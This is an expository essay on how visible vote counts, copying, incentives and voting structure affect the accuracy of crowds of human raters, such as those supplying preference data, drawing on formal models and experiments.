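The lone voter is right in two-thirds of these splits, so a fourth rater who knows nothing should vote with the minority. This strategy works in this small example whenever fewer than half the raters know the answer. If the fourth rater could see the order of the votes, they would know for certain which answer is right, because only an informed rater would be the first to break from the lead. But using the minority's vote requires a good idea of how many raters are informed and how everyone else responds to the tally.

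A page may show how many people liked an answer but not how many read it and moved on. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) model this situation in *Aggregate information cascades*. People decide in a random order without knowing their own position, and each learns only how many earlier people took the visible action. Guarino and colleagues prove that a cascade can form on the visible action but never on the hidden one. A likely reason is that someone who sees no likes can't tell whether earlier readers disliked the answer or whether there were no earlier readers, so a low count is never strong enough evidence to outweigh favourable private information. For preference data, this implies that a like counter can more easily lead people to keep liking a bad answer than to keep passing over a good one. However, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck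 did observe cascades on the hidden action in the laboratory.

The prediction changes if raters know how many people have voted. In Zhao's model, each earlier vote appears with a probability that depends on the option chosen. Suppose a website shows each vote for A with probability 0.8 and each vote for B with probability 0.2. A rater who knows that 100 people have voted sees 40 votes for A and 10 for B. Dividing 40 by 0.8 and 10 by 0.2 gives 50 votes each, so the crowd is evenly split despite the apparent lead for A. Even if votes for B never appear, the rater can find their number by subtracting the votes for A from the total.

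Zhao proves that raters who see only such counts choose correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as more people vote. In the proof, a rater uses the corrected counts to imitate a randomly chosen predecessor, which makes the rater as accurate as the average predecessor, and then does slightly better by adding private information. The theorem requires raters to reason correctly and to know both the display probabilities and how many people came before them. The display probabilities must stay fixed, the website must draw a new sample of votes for each rater, and at most one option can be permanently hidden. The theorem also assumes private information strong enough to rule out ordinary cascades, which the 60% crowd lacks, so it shows only that a selective display needn't prevent learning when nothing else prevents it.

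In *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026), each person chooses between a safe option and a risky one after seeing how many of the last m people chose the risky one, as on a page that shows totals for the last ten choices. Some people know the risky option's quality. Some would choose it whatever its quality, and the rest want it only if they are sufficiently confident that it is good. Nobody knows when the process began.

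Antić and Pei prove that when m is at least 2, a unanimous run for the risky option becomes stronger evidence of quality as uninformed people become more likely to join it. For example, suppose m is 2, one person in five knows the quality, and half of all people choose the option regardless. If uninformed people never copy, two choices in a row for the risky option are 1.44 times as common when it is good as when it is bad. If they always copy a unanimous run, the ratio is 1.6.

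Copying in this model hides no private information, because the people who copy have none and the informed never copy, so the result doesn't contradict the cascade argument. Someone who sees two choices of the same option in a row can't tell whether they end a run of two or of two hundred. When uninformed people copy, a run ends only when an informed person refuses, so long runs are more common when the option is good. The result can reverse if seeing others choose the risky option is the only way to learn that it exists. The basic model's outcomes are the same whether or not people can see the order of the last m choices.

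### Raters who vote repeatedly or exchange evidence

The models so far give each rater a single vote. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) models people who choose repeatedly. In each period, every person receives new private information and sees the earlier choices of their neighbours in a network. They can all learn the right answer eventually, so Brandl measures how quickly their mistakes disappear. The chance of a mistake after t periods is roughly e^(−rt), where r is the rate of learning.

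If a hundred people pooled independent information, the learning rate r would be a hundred times as high as for one person alone. Brandl proves that when people see only each other's choices, the slowest learner's rate can't exceed a limit that depends on the quality of individual information and not on the number of people, the shape of the network or the strategies they use. The proof assumes that no single piece of information is overwhelmingly strong. The limit exists because people can make very few mistakes only if they go along with a unanimous group even when their own evidence points the other way, and their choices then no longer reveal that evidence. A larger panel of raters who revise their votes after seeing each other's would therefore lose most of its information.

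Letting raters share evidence instead of votes works as a remedy in Bikhchandani and colleagues' comparison, where everyone sees all the evidence. *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulated a less complete exchange. Each of 100 simulated people started with one piece of evidence of known reliability, correct about 59% of the time on average. They met in pairs and passed on their most reliable evidence, with their current belief determining how much they shared from each side. The researchers varied how much evidence people could pass on at each meeting and how strongly they preferred to meet others with similar beliefs.

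Exchanging more evidence brought everyone to the right answer when people met others regardless of belief. When they mostly met people who agreed with them, it split the population into two confident camps and gave the worst results of all. With little evidence per meeting, results were moderate in both cases. Even in the worst conditions, people's beliefs usually became somewhat more accurate on average.

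This is a simulation, not a theorem, and its participants are the "perfect processors of information" that Stein and colleagues describe only in the sense that they weigh each piece of evidence correctly. They don't consider that a partner who favours B will mostly pass on evidence for B. The people in Zhao's model do correct for this kind of selection, and they learn. The simulation suggests a risk in showing raters mainly the comments of others who voted as they did.

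### When raters don't reason this carefully

Real raters don't calculate odds or work out which earlier votes were copies. But the basic cascade needs much less than that. Suppose raters simply follow their own information until one answer leads by k votes, and copy the leader from then on. In the 60% example, the chance that the crowd settles on A is

$$\frac{1}{1+(2/3)^k}$$

| Lead at which raters start copying | Chance that the crowd is right | Average number of votes before copying starts |
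|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 69% | 4 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 |
| 10 | 98% | 48 |

A rater who reasons perfectly starts copying at a lead of two, and so does a naive rater who treats every vote in the tally as an independent judgement, because two such judgements outweigh one. The 69% figure therefore applies to both. Raters who give others' judgement too little weight are more accurate as a group. If they are right 60% of the time but think others are right only 55% of the time, they wait for a lead of three before copying, and the crowd's accuracy rises to 77%. Brandl describes a more general result by Arieli and colleagues, that people who mildly underestimate the quality of others' information are less likely to herd on the wrong option.

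Naive raters differ from careful ones in how confident they become. When the tally is 100 to 0 for A, a careful rater still puts the chance that A is right at 69%, while a naive rater is virtually certain of it. This overconfidence removes most of the protection that well-informed raters provide. An expert who is right 95% of the time should overrule a cascade of any length among ordinary raters, but an expert who counts every vote as independent will follow the majority once its lead reaches eight. If one rater in fifty is such an expert and the wrong answer leads by two, there is an 89% chance that the next six raters are all ordinary and extend the lead to eight. Even raters whose evidence can be arbitrarily strong may fail to correct a naive crowd, because each copied vote increases the evidence they need to overrule it.

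Brandl's limit holds for any strategy, including crude rules of thumb, so it still applies when raters copy naively. Antić and Pei's calculation partly holds, because it depends on how often uninformed people join a unanimous run, not why. Whether joining is wise does depend on their reasoning. The advice to follow the minority fails if earlier raters didn't copy the way the next rater assumes. Zhao's result also depends on accurate beliefs. In one version, where raters know whose votes are missing, an arbitrarily small error in their beliefs about the display probabilities can prevent learning. Raters who wrongly believe that every vote for A appears will read each missing vote as a vote for B, and they repeat the mistake indefinitely.

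Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues studied cascades among people who make errors. A small calculation suggests how such errors can sometimes keep votes informative. Suppose that during a cascade on A, raters whose information favours B vote for B 10% of the time, and all other raters vote for A. About 4% of votes will then be for B if A is better, and about 6% if B is better. Over thousands of votes, an analyst who knew how raters behave could tell these cases apart, although the majority would favour A in both. If raters instead vote for B at random, regardless of their own information, those votes give no evidence about which option is better. All of these calculations also assume that copying starts at a particular lead, whereas some people copy an option in proportion to its popularity.

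## Recognising when raters with little information can still be right together

Suppose raters use no private information and choose each option with probability equal to its visible share of the votes. Voting starts with one vote for A and one for B. If A later has 30% of the votes, the next rater chooses A with probability 0.3. This process is called a Pólya urn because it works like repeatedly drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

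The chance that A gains both of the next two votes is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. The chance that B gains both is also ⅓, as is the chance that each gains one. Similarly, A is equally likely to gain any number of the next hundred votes, from 0 to 100. A's share eventually settles, because one vote hardly changes a tally of thousands, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer could easily mistake this stable share for the raters' judgement, but it depends only on chance, mostly in the first few votes, and copying has created no information about which answer is better.

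Copying in proportion doesn't erase the information in the blind votes either, though it adds some noise. If a hundred blind votes split sixty to forty for A and everyone afterwards copies in proportion, A's expected share stays at 60% and A keeps its majority about 98% of the time. If there are only ten blind votes and they split six to four, it does so about 75% of the time.

### Popularity as a prior

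The result changes if each rater also makes one unreliable check. Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, describe a person who first picks an option to consider, with a probability equal to its share of earlier choices. The person then looks at one recent sign of that option's quality, which is either good or bad. If the sign is good, the person adopts the option with probability η, which is above one half, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − η. Among people who adopt something, the chance of ending up with option j is

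$$\frac{p_j\,\ell_j}{\sum_k p_k\,\ell_k}$$

where p_j is the option's current share and ℓ_j is η after a good sign and 1 − η after a bad one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior belief is multiplied by the strength of new evidence. Popularity is the prior and the check is the evidence. Nobody needs to calculate anything or remember earlier rounds.

In the two-answer example, suppose raters who consider A adopt it 60% of the time and raters who consider B adopt it 40% of the time. Each round of voting then multiplies the odds on A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In a very large crowd that starts evenly split, A's share rises from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77%, 84% and 88% over five rounds.

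Raters avoid an information cascade here because they don't simply choose the more popular answer. When answer A has 69% of the votes, nearly a third of raters still consider answer B first, and some of them adopt it, so their checks continue to affect the votes.

With only two answers, the extra rounds add little for a developer who wants to know the winner, because a large crowd making independent checks already gives A a 60% majority in the first round. The method is more useful when there are too many options for anyone to examine. Suppose there are a thousand answers, and people who consider the best one adopt it 60% of the time, while people who consider any other adopt it 40% of the time. In a very large crowd, the best answer starts with 0.1% of the votes and has about 60% after eighteen rounds, even though no one looks at more than one answer per round.

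The result also depends on what raters can do after rejecting an answer. The calculation assumes they can sit out or start again, but in an ordinary pairwise comparison, someone who considers A and rejects it may have to vote for B. In that case, 60% of those who consider A vote for it, and 60% of those who consider B reject it and vote for A. A therefore gets 60% of the votes in every round whatever the visible count was, so popularity has no effect.

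A website is also more likely to show a running total than the latest round, so new votes would change the share much more slowly. Starting from twenty votes split evenly, A would need a total of about 5,000 votes to reach 88%. A's share still approaches 100% eventually, even if each option starts with one vote. This is very different from the Pólya urn, although the only change is one weak check per vote.

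Krafft and colleagues compared their model with a year of activity by 57,455 users of eToro, a trading platform where people can set their accounts to mimic another user's trades. They measured a trader's popularity by the number of mimickers and used recent returns as the check. Popular traders gained more new mimickers than unpopular ones, but only if they were performing well. None of five alternative models reproduced this interaction. The model also fitted the data better when it weighted traders in direct proportion to their popularity than when it gave large followings more or less weight than that.

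The researchers repeated the analysis on a second year of data and got similar results, although a model based on popularity alone came closer to matching theirs than it had in the first year. They had revised their model once after starting to use the second year's data, partly for theoretical reasons, so it wasn't a fully independent test. The data concern how users decide whom to mimic, while the claim that such a group decides well comes from a proof and simulations. In the simulations, even small departures from proportional copying made the group's choices much worse, but misjudging how reliable the checks were did little harm.

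### What the formal guarantee requires

Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi (2017), in *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups*, prove a guarantee for a version of this process. They measure regret, which is the best option's chance of being good in a given round minus the average chance among the options people actually chose. They show that the group's regret after enough rounds is at most 6δ, where

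$$\delta = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

and β is the probability of adopting an option after a good sign. The probability after a bad sign is 1 − β. The theorem applies when β is above 0.5 and no more than about 0.73.

For β = 0.6, δ is about 0.41 and the bound is 2.4. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for the two-answer example. Weaker checks tighten the bound but require a larger group. With two options, the bound falls below 1 only when δ is less than 1/6, and the group must then contain roughly 2³⁶ (69 billion) people. A separate theorem for an infinitely large group halves the bound to 3δ, which still exceeds 1 when β = 0.6. The guarantee is therefore better evidence about what makes the process work than about how well a few hundred raters would do.

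One condition is that people keep getting new evidence. In the theorem, each option produces a new sign of its quality every round, independent of earlier rounds, and everyone who considers the option sees the same sign. A misleading sign moves the whole group the wrong way for one round, and later signs correct the error. Raters judging a fixed pair of answers usually don't get new signs, so they need independent checks instead, with different raters noticing different things.

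If all raters consult the same web page in every round, the process counts the same evidence repeatedly. After five rounds, A could have 88% of the votes even though the page gives A only a 60% chance of being right. A shared misconception is worse. If it reverses the adoption rates, so that raters adopt A 40% of the time and B 60%, A's share falls from 50% to 12% in five rounds.

The group also needs some people to explore. In Celis and colleagues' model, a small fraction of people choose which option to consider at random, ignoring popularity. Without them, an option that loses all its votes can never return. Suppose only five people vote in each round, each with a 60% chance of choosing A. There is a 1% chance that all five choose B in the first round, after which nobody would consider A again. But exploration also keeps sending people back to the worse answer, so if one person in twenty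 explores, A's share in the 60/40 example levels off at about 95%.

People who copy without checking slow the process down. If 90% of the crowd copies the previous round in exact proportion and the other 10% checks, A takes about 55 rounds instead of five to reach 88%. Celis and colleagues note that a group that only copies doesn't always converge on the best option. A group that only checks doesn't either, because earlier evidence is recorded only in the options' popularity, which such a group ignores.

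### How many copiers a crowd can include

Copying is more dangerous when it is stronger than proportional. Yang, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance*, divide a large population into individual learners, who evaluate two options for themselves, and social learners, who copy. An option's merit, m, is the share of people who would choose it after evaluating all the evidence themselves. In the two-answer example, m is 0.6 for A.

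The outcome depends on how copiers respond to the visible share. Let f(x) be the probability that a copier chooses A when A's share is x. Jędrzejewski and Hernández (2023), in *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning*, give the equation for the share at which the crowd settles. If a fraction s of choices are copies, it is

$$x = (1-s)\,m + s\,f(x)$$

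If copiers follow the share in exact proportion, f(x) = x and the solution is x = m. The crowd settles at 60% for A whether a tenth or nine-tenths of choices are copies. The equation fails to determine the share only when everyone copies, as in the Pólya urn.

Very large groups can therefore tolerate many proportional copiers, but in smaller groups A's share fluctuates around 60%. In a group of 1,000 people who keep revising their votes, I calculate roughly that A is ahead at any given moment about 98% of the time if 90% of choices are copies, and about 75% of the time if 99% are. With those rates of copying, 100 and 10 of the thousand votes at any one time come from people judging for themselves, and A's chances of being ahead are close to what that many blind votes would give.

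Now suppose each copier looks at two randomly chosen earlier votes, follows them if they agree, and draws another two if they don't. When 60% of votes are for A, such a copier chooses A with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. This exaggerates whatever lead exists, and a large crowd settles at quite different levels:

| Share of choices that are copies | A's final share if copiers follow the visible share in proportion | A's final share if copiers follow two votes that agree |
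|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 60% | 91% if A starts above about 47%, otherwise 14% |
| All | Any share is possible | Close to 100% or 0%, depending on which answer starts ahead |

When 50% of raters copy others, the copying increases the better answer's lead. When 80% copy, the crowd can settle at either of two levels of support for A, the better answer. A few bad early votes can leave support for A at 14% indefinitely, even though the fifth of raters who still judge for themselves favour A.

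Yang and colleagues call the point where the second outcome appears the critical share of copiers. When the two options have equal merit, it is

$$s_c = \frac{1}{f'(0.5)}$$

where f′(0.5) is the slope of the copying curve at an even split. If an extra percentage point of visible support for A makes copiers 1.5 points more likely to choose it, the critical share is two-thirds. For the rule of following two agreeing votes, the slope is 2 and the critical share is one half. A difference in merit raises the limit. With A at 60%, that rule doesn't produce a second outcome until about two-thirds of choices are copies. If the slope is 1 or less, there is no critical share and, in a large population, the majority favours the option with higher merit.

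A developer would therefore need to know the shape of the copying curve as well as how many raters copy. Yang and colleagues mention a hypothesis that people who want to fit in copy more than proportionally, while people who want to be right copy proportionally or less. They say it needs more research, and the cascade model gives a reason to doubt it. Raters in that model care only about being right, yet once one answer leads by two votes they copy it regardless of their own information, which is about as steep a response as possible.

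The number of copiers can also change with the task. In an online experiment with 699 people, Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland found that people conformed more on harder tasks and copied more in larger groups. Copiers may therefore be most likely to exceed the critical share on the difficult questions where a developer most wants a large crowd's help.

In this model, the final share is the same whether 80% of people always copy or everyone copies 80% of the time. Jędrzejewski and Hernández prove that only the average rate of copying affects the final share, provided the copying curve is symmetric, meaning that copiers respond to a given level of support for A the same way as to that level of support for B. A person who keeps their current answer unless two others both disagree has an asymmetric curve, because their response depends on the answer they already hold. With such people, a crowd split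 into habitual copiers and independent judges can settle at a different share from a crowd where everyone does some of each.

In Yang and colleagues' model, a misconception shared by most individual learners gives the wrong answer the higher merit, so merit is not the same as truth. Yang and colleagues also leave open what happens when several individual learners get their information from the same news source.

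Copiers can occasionally improve the result. In an extension of the model, people who hold the less popular view are more stubborn than the others. When there are few copiers, this stubborn minority can win over the group. With enough copiers, the majority's preference can prevail, as Iain Couzin and colleagues found in an earlier study of uninformed members of animal groups. This helps raters reach the right answer only if the minority is wrong, and the minority could be experts who refuse to follow a popular error.

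Moderate copying also works better than either extreme in other models. González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues (2011), in *Threshold Learning Dynamics in Social Networks*, simulated people who adjust their choice when support for it among others crosses a threshold. The population learned the correct answer only when that threshold was in an intermediate range, and the outcome changed abruptly on either side.

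Feedback about mistakes widens the range of copying strengths over which groups stay accurate. In *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026), simulated individuals occasionally learn that their last action was wrong and respond by switching between using others' messages and ignoring them. In these simulations, the range is broad enough that nobody has to set the copying strength precisely.

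Feedback may even help a crowd overcome a bias that most members share. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* models people who repeatedly choose between a safe and a risky option and see what they earn. Most of them avoid the risky option even when it pays better. Moderate copying can correct this, although very strong copying can leave the group stuck on the worse option. But preference raters rarely learn whether an answer they chose was right, so these results apply to them only if a developer tells them.

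### Paying people to improve the group's answer

Raters can also lose their independence without seeing one another's votes, if the way they are paid teaches them all to rely on the same kind of evidence. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026) studies a simulated population that repeatedly predicts a binary outcome. The outcome depends on many factors, but each person watches only one and forms an opinion from it. The group's prediction is the sign of the summed opinions. After many rounds, people compare their average earnings and tend to copy the factor and weight used by someone who earned more.

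If raters earn more for being individually accurate, they all gradually adopt the single most predictive check. Suppose raters could judge answers by any of five independent checks, one of which is right 70% of the time and the others 65%. They would all move to the 70% check, and the majority would then be right 70% of the time, however many raters there were. If they split equally among the five checks, the majority would be right 78% of the time, but no individual has a reason to switch because anyone using a 65% check would earn less.

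An alternative that Wang and Plotkin's group published in 2025 pays people for moving the group towards the truth. They call it feedback. If Y is the true outcome, Ŷ the group's prediction and Y_A one person's opinion, each person receives

$$\pi_A = Y_A\,(Y - \hat{Y})$$

With outcomes and opinions coded as +1 or −1, nobody earns anything when the group is right. When it is wrong, people who were right gain 2 and people who shared the group's mistake lose 2. The crowd in which everyone uses the 70% check is wrong in 30% of rounds, so its members lose an average of 0.6 per round. A newcomer using one of the 65% checks is right in 65% of those rounds and gains an average of 0.18 over all rounds. Others imitate the newcomer, and the crowd spreads across the checks until no strategy earns more than another.

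On problems where the factors add together, Wang and colleagues prove that this payment steadily reduces the group's error, and their simulated groups became almost perfectly accurate.

Mann and Helbing (2017) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*. They found that market-like payments lead to herding and too little diversity. They proposed paying people for accurate opinions that only a minority of the group holds, which produced nearly optimal group predictions in their model. There is also some evidence that pay affects how much real people copy each other. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, 2019) reports an experiment on individual and group rewards, and its title summarises the result.

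To use any of these payments, a developer has to know the true outcome, which preference data often lack. Taking the majority's choice as the truth doesn't solve the problem. Under the feedback formula, Y would always equal Ŷ, so every payment would be zero. Under personal accuracy pay, raters would earn money for agreeing with the majority. A developer could calculate the payments on answers that experts have checked, if raters can't tell which answers those are, but this wouldn't help with matters of taste or policy.

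People in these models imitate the strategy of someone who has earned more over many rounds, then apply it to new evidence. This also differs from following a visible count, because a rater who sees that 70% chose A learns nothing about how those people judged or whether they have been right before. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* identifies a related behaviour, copying people according to how well they are doing, as the main reason human groups succeeded at a search task. The incentive models therefore give a developer a reason to let raters learn from colleagues with good records, but no reason to show them a tally.

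### When one layer of voting isn't enough

A simple vote can't solve some problems, even with the right payments. Suppose short answers are good for simple questions and long answers are good for complex ones, while the other two combinations are bad. Half the raters see only the length of the answer, and the other half see only the question.

Let a be the net support that a short answer adds to "good", and −a the support that a long one adds. Let b and −b be the same for simple and complex questions, and c the support from people who always vote the same way. The vote gets all four cases right only if

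- a + b + c and −a − b + c are both positive, for the two good combinations;
- a − b + c and −a + b + c are both negative, for the two bad ones.

The first pair adds up to 2c, which must be positive, and the second pair also adds up to 2c, which must be negative, so no set of votes can satisfy both. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the payments, a single layer of voting cannot solve non-linear problems, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. In their simulations of such problems, a single vote did no better than chance.

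Nine raters in three groups can solve the example. The first group contains one rater who votes "good" for short answers, one who votes "good" for simple questions, and one who always votes "bad". Its majority votes "good" only when the answer is short and the question is simple. The second group does the same for long answers and complex questions, and the third always votes "good". A majority of the three groups then gives the right verdict in all four cases.

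Raters need the right incentives to arrive at such an arrangement on their own. The feedback payment fails here because it rewards or penalises people in groups that had no influence on the result. Wang and colleagues replace it with marginal feedback, which pays people only if removing their opinion, or adding a second copy of it, could have changed their group's verdict. In simulations with about 10,000 people in 101 groups, this gave 92 to 97% accuracy on four problems with two factors each. On a harder problem with six factors, the best two-layer arrangement reached only 57%, compared with 87% for three layers and 90% for four. For these non-linear problems, an intermediate number of groups worked best, because very small groups contained too few different strategies and very large ones left too few group verdicts to combine.

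How limited single-layer voting is depends on how much information each rater can combine. A rater who reads both the question and the answer can notice that a long reply doesn't suit a simple question, so a single vote among such raters can handle the example. The problem returns when a developer assigns different aspects of an answer to different raters, as Coyne suggests doing with factual accuracy and tone. If a confident tone is good in a correct answer and bad in a wrong one, raters who see only the tone can't judge it properly, and adding their votes to the fact-checkers' votes won't capture how tone and accuracy interact.

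## Checking the theory against experiments with people

The models predict that a visible vote count makes a crowd's verdict depend on its earliest votes, and that the damage grows with how strongly people respond to the count. Experiments mostly support these predictions when people choose between options one after another. The results are mixed when people estimate a number and can then revise it, and some groups became more accurate after seeing each other's answers.

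### Votes about taste

In the best-known experiment on taste, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 14,341 people visited an online music market where they could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others were split among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

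Visible download counts widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs and made it harder to predict which songs would become popular. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of downloads than when it scattered them across a grid. The researchers judged a song's quality by how often people downloaded it when they couldn't see the counts. By that measure, top-quality songs seldom flopped and the weakest seldom became hits, but otherwise a song could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. A repeat of the design with 2,930 participants gave similar results.

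Nobody in the music market was wrong about a song, so the harm is to the measurement of preferences. A developer who collects votes only once to learn what share of people prefer an answer sees just one of the results the vote could have produced.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor used a working website to test the effect of a single vote. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* describes the site as a news aggregator similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave some new comments a fake up-vote, gave others a fake down-vote and left the rest alone. The experiment included 101,281 comments. Random assignment matters because a high score on an ordinary comment could come from its quality or from earlier votes.

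A fake up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the paper's abstract, which The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* reprints. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5% of readers would otherwise up-vote a comment, 6.6% would do so after a fake up-vote. Users corrected the fake down-votes instead of adding to them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that later ratings depend on which ratings happened to come first.

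Muchnik and his colleagues attribute the herding to changed opinions, more people voting, and the site's general tendency toward up-votes. Paid raters usually have to vote on every pair they receive, so seeing a vote count can't change whether they vote, though it can still change their opinions. The effect varied by topic and by whether users were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies, so the 25% figure may not hold elsewhere.

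### Choices with a right answer

Economists have tested the cascade model in the laboratory since 1997, when Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt first documented cascades there. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. One of the main findings, from Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of many experiments, is that people follow their own information more often than they should if they want to be right. Later work found a weaker form of the same tendency. In the cascade model, this tendency makes the group more accurate.

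People also fail to allow for copying by others. In an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, four participants chose simultaneously in each period after seeing the choices from earlier periods. Because all four had seen the same earlier choices, their own choices repeated some of the same evidence, and a careful observer would give those choices less weight. Participants rarely did so, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring earlier choices. A website creates a similar problem when many raters see the same tally at the same time.

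*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger experiment, which collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 ordinary questions from 1,707 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The questions covered 50 subjects, including flags, dog breeds, prices and film ratings. Of these questions, 600 were multiple-choice and 400 asked for a number. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see no one else's answers, the three most recent answers, the three most confident answers, or the crowd's current answer. For multiple-choice questions, the crowd's current answer was a ranked list of the three most popular options. The first three people to answer each question saw no one else's answers.

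| What people saw | Crowd right on multiple-choice questions | Crowd's average rank on numerical questions | Crowd's average relative error on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 66 | 0.22 |
| Three most recent answers | 72% | 69 | 0.17 |
| Three most confident answers | 71% | 67 | 0.16 |
| The crowd's current answer | 67% | 63 | 0.19 |

(A rank of 66 means that the crowd did better than 66% of people who answered alone.) Showing the current answer led the crowd to get about 30 fewer of the 600 multiple-choice questions right. The harm was greatest when the first three answers were poor. Crowds that saw only three recent or confident answers recovered from a bad start, but crowds that saw the current answer didn't, even though their display included the number of people who had answered. Hard questions are more likely to start badly, but that can't explain the difference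 between displays, because the displays were assigned at random.

The observed fall of five percentage points is much smaller than the cascade model's prediction for the two-answer example, where a visible tally cuts the crowd's accuracy from 98% to 69%. But the model predicts smaller losses on easier questions and gains on questions that mislead most people. Suppose people answering alone are right 70% of the time on the questions that the blind crowd got right, and 30% of the time on the rest. If there are two options and people copy once one leads by two votes, the crowd would be right on 65% of questions overall. With 80% and 20% instead, it would be right on 69%. The observed 67% falls between these figures, which supports the model somewhat, although many of the real questions had more than two options and they varied much more in difficulty.

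Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt reached the same conclusion about sequential choices in their 2021 paper *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. A bad start may matter less as more people choose. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* examines what happens to an inferior option once it has become popular, and its title suggests that the early mistake gets corrected. We might expect this from the popularity model, in which even a weak check by each voter eventually favours the better option. However, a rating project that collects a few dozen votes per pair may stop long before that happens.

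### Choosing repeatedly

Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland measured how strongly people copy each other. In their online experiment, 573 people played in groups and 126 played alone, choosing among three slot machines for 70 rounds. Players in groups saw how many others had chosen each machine. After round 40, one of the poor machines became the best of the three, and nobody told the players.

The researchers fitted a copying curve to the choices. An exponent of 1 means players copied in proportion to an option's popularity, and a higher exponent means they favoured the popular option more than proportionally. The average exponent was 1.65 when the machines were easy to tell apart, 3.00 at medium difficulty and 2.67 when they were hard to tell apart. But players gave others' choices an average weight of only about 0.3 and relied on their own experience for the rest.

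For two equally good options, these exponents imply a critical share of copiers of roughly 61%, 33% and 37% at the three levels of difficulty. A weight of 0.3 is below all three, but only slightly at medium difficulty. At that level, groups did better than lone players before the change but briefly did worse after it, and larger groups were more likely to stay with the outdated machine. On the easy version, larger groups adapted better than smaller ones. Extreme herding, in which a group settles on a machine regardless of its quality, didn't occur.

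*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* also tested its model on 585 people and confirmed that copying can correct a common bias against worthwhile risks. In both experiments, people could learn from their own winnings, which preference raters usually can't do.

### Seeing choices and seeing evidence

Agranov and colleagues used nearly the same numbers as the two-answer example. Their 606 participants guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Each draw matched the urn's majority colour 60% of the time. A game lasted twenty rounds, and every player received a new draw after each guess. Players saw only their own draws, their own draws and the group's guesses, everyone's draws, or everyone's draws and guesses. Most groups had eight members. A correct guess in one randomly chosen round paid $20, and a wrong one paid $5.

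Players who saw others' guesses did better than those who saw only their own draws, and players who saw everyone's draws did better still. Even when players could see everyone's draws, seeing the guesses as well raised the rate of correct guesses by about 5%. A perfect reasoner would have gained nothing from the guesses, which contained no new evidence. But many players made mistakes when the draws were nearly balanced, and in those cases they relied on the others' guesses. Their rate of choosing the colour with more draws rose from 73% to 79%. When the draws clearly favoured one colour, they mostly ignored the others' guesses.

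Groups of eight outperformed groups of four by about 10% when players could see everyone's draws and guesses, but the two sizes did equally well when players could see only guesses. The equal performance is what we would expect from Brandl's limit on learning from others' choices, although that limit concerns the very long run.

The 5% gain doesn't show that a developer should display votes. It came from people who already had all the evidence and needed help combining it, whereas a preference rater doesn't normally see what other raters noticed. The experiment also scores people individually, while a developer uses the combined vote. In the paper's theoretical benchmark, a player who sees only private draws is right 81% of the time by the last round, and one who also sees others' guesses is right 90%. The majority of eight players who never saw each other's guesses would be right about 97%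 of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

### Estimates that improve while diversity falls

In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions on topics such as geography and crime statistics. Each student answered each question several times, and in some conditions saw the group's average or everyone's estimates between attempts. The students' estimates moved closer together, but the group's answer did not become more accurate. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that the students still became more confident. Lorenz and his colleagues concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds.

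Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more favourable conclusion in 2017, using 34 groups of 40 people. According to Simoiu and colleagues, who cite the experiment under Scott Page's name, the average estimate became more accurate after people communicated if everyone in the network was equally influential, but if a few people occupied central positions, the group's accuracy depended on how accurate those people were. Becker and his colleagues say the average improved because people with accurate first estimates tended to revise them less.

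An identity in Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, shows how both results are possible:

$$\text{average squared error of individuals} = \text{squared error of the average} + \text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and their mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 90, 120 and 150. They see their average, 120, and revise toward it:

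| | Estimates | Average | Squared error of the average | Diversity | Average squared error of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 90, 120, 150 | 120 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Both outer estimates move halfway | 105, 120, 135 | 120 | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| The most accurate person moves less | 93, 120, 135 | 116 | 256 | 302 | 558 |
| The most accurate person moves more | 105, 120, 147 | 124 | 576 | 302 | 878 |

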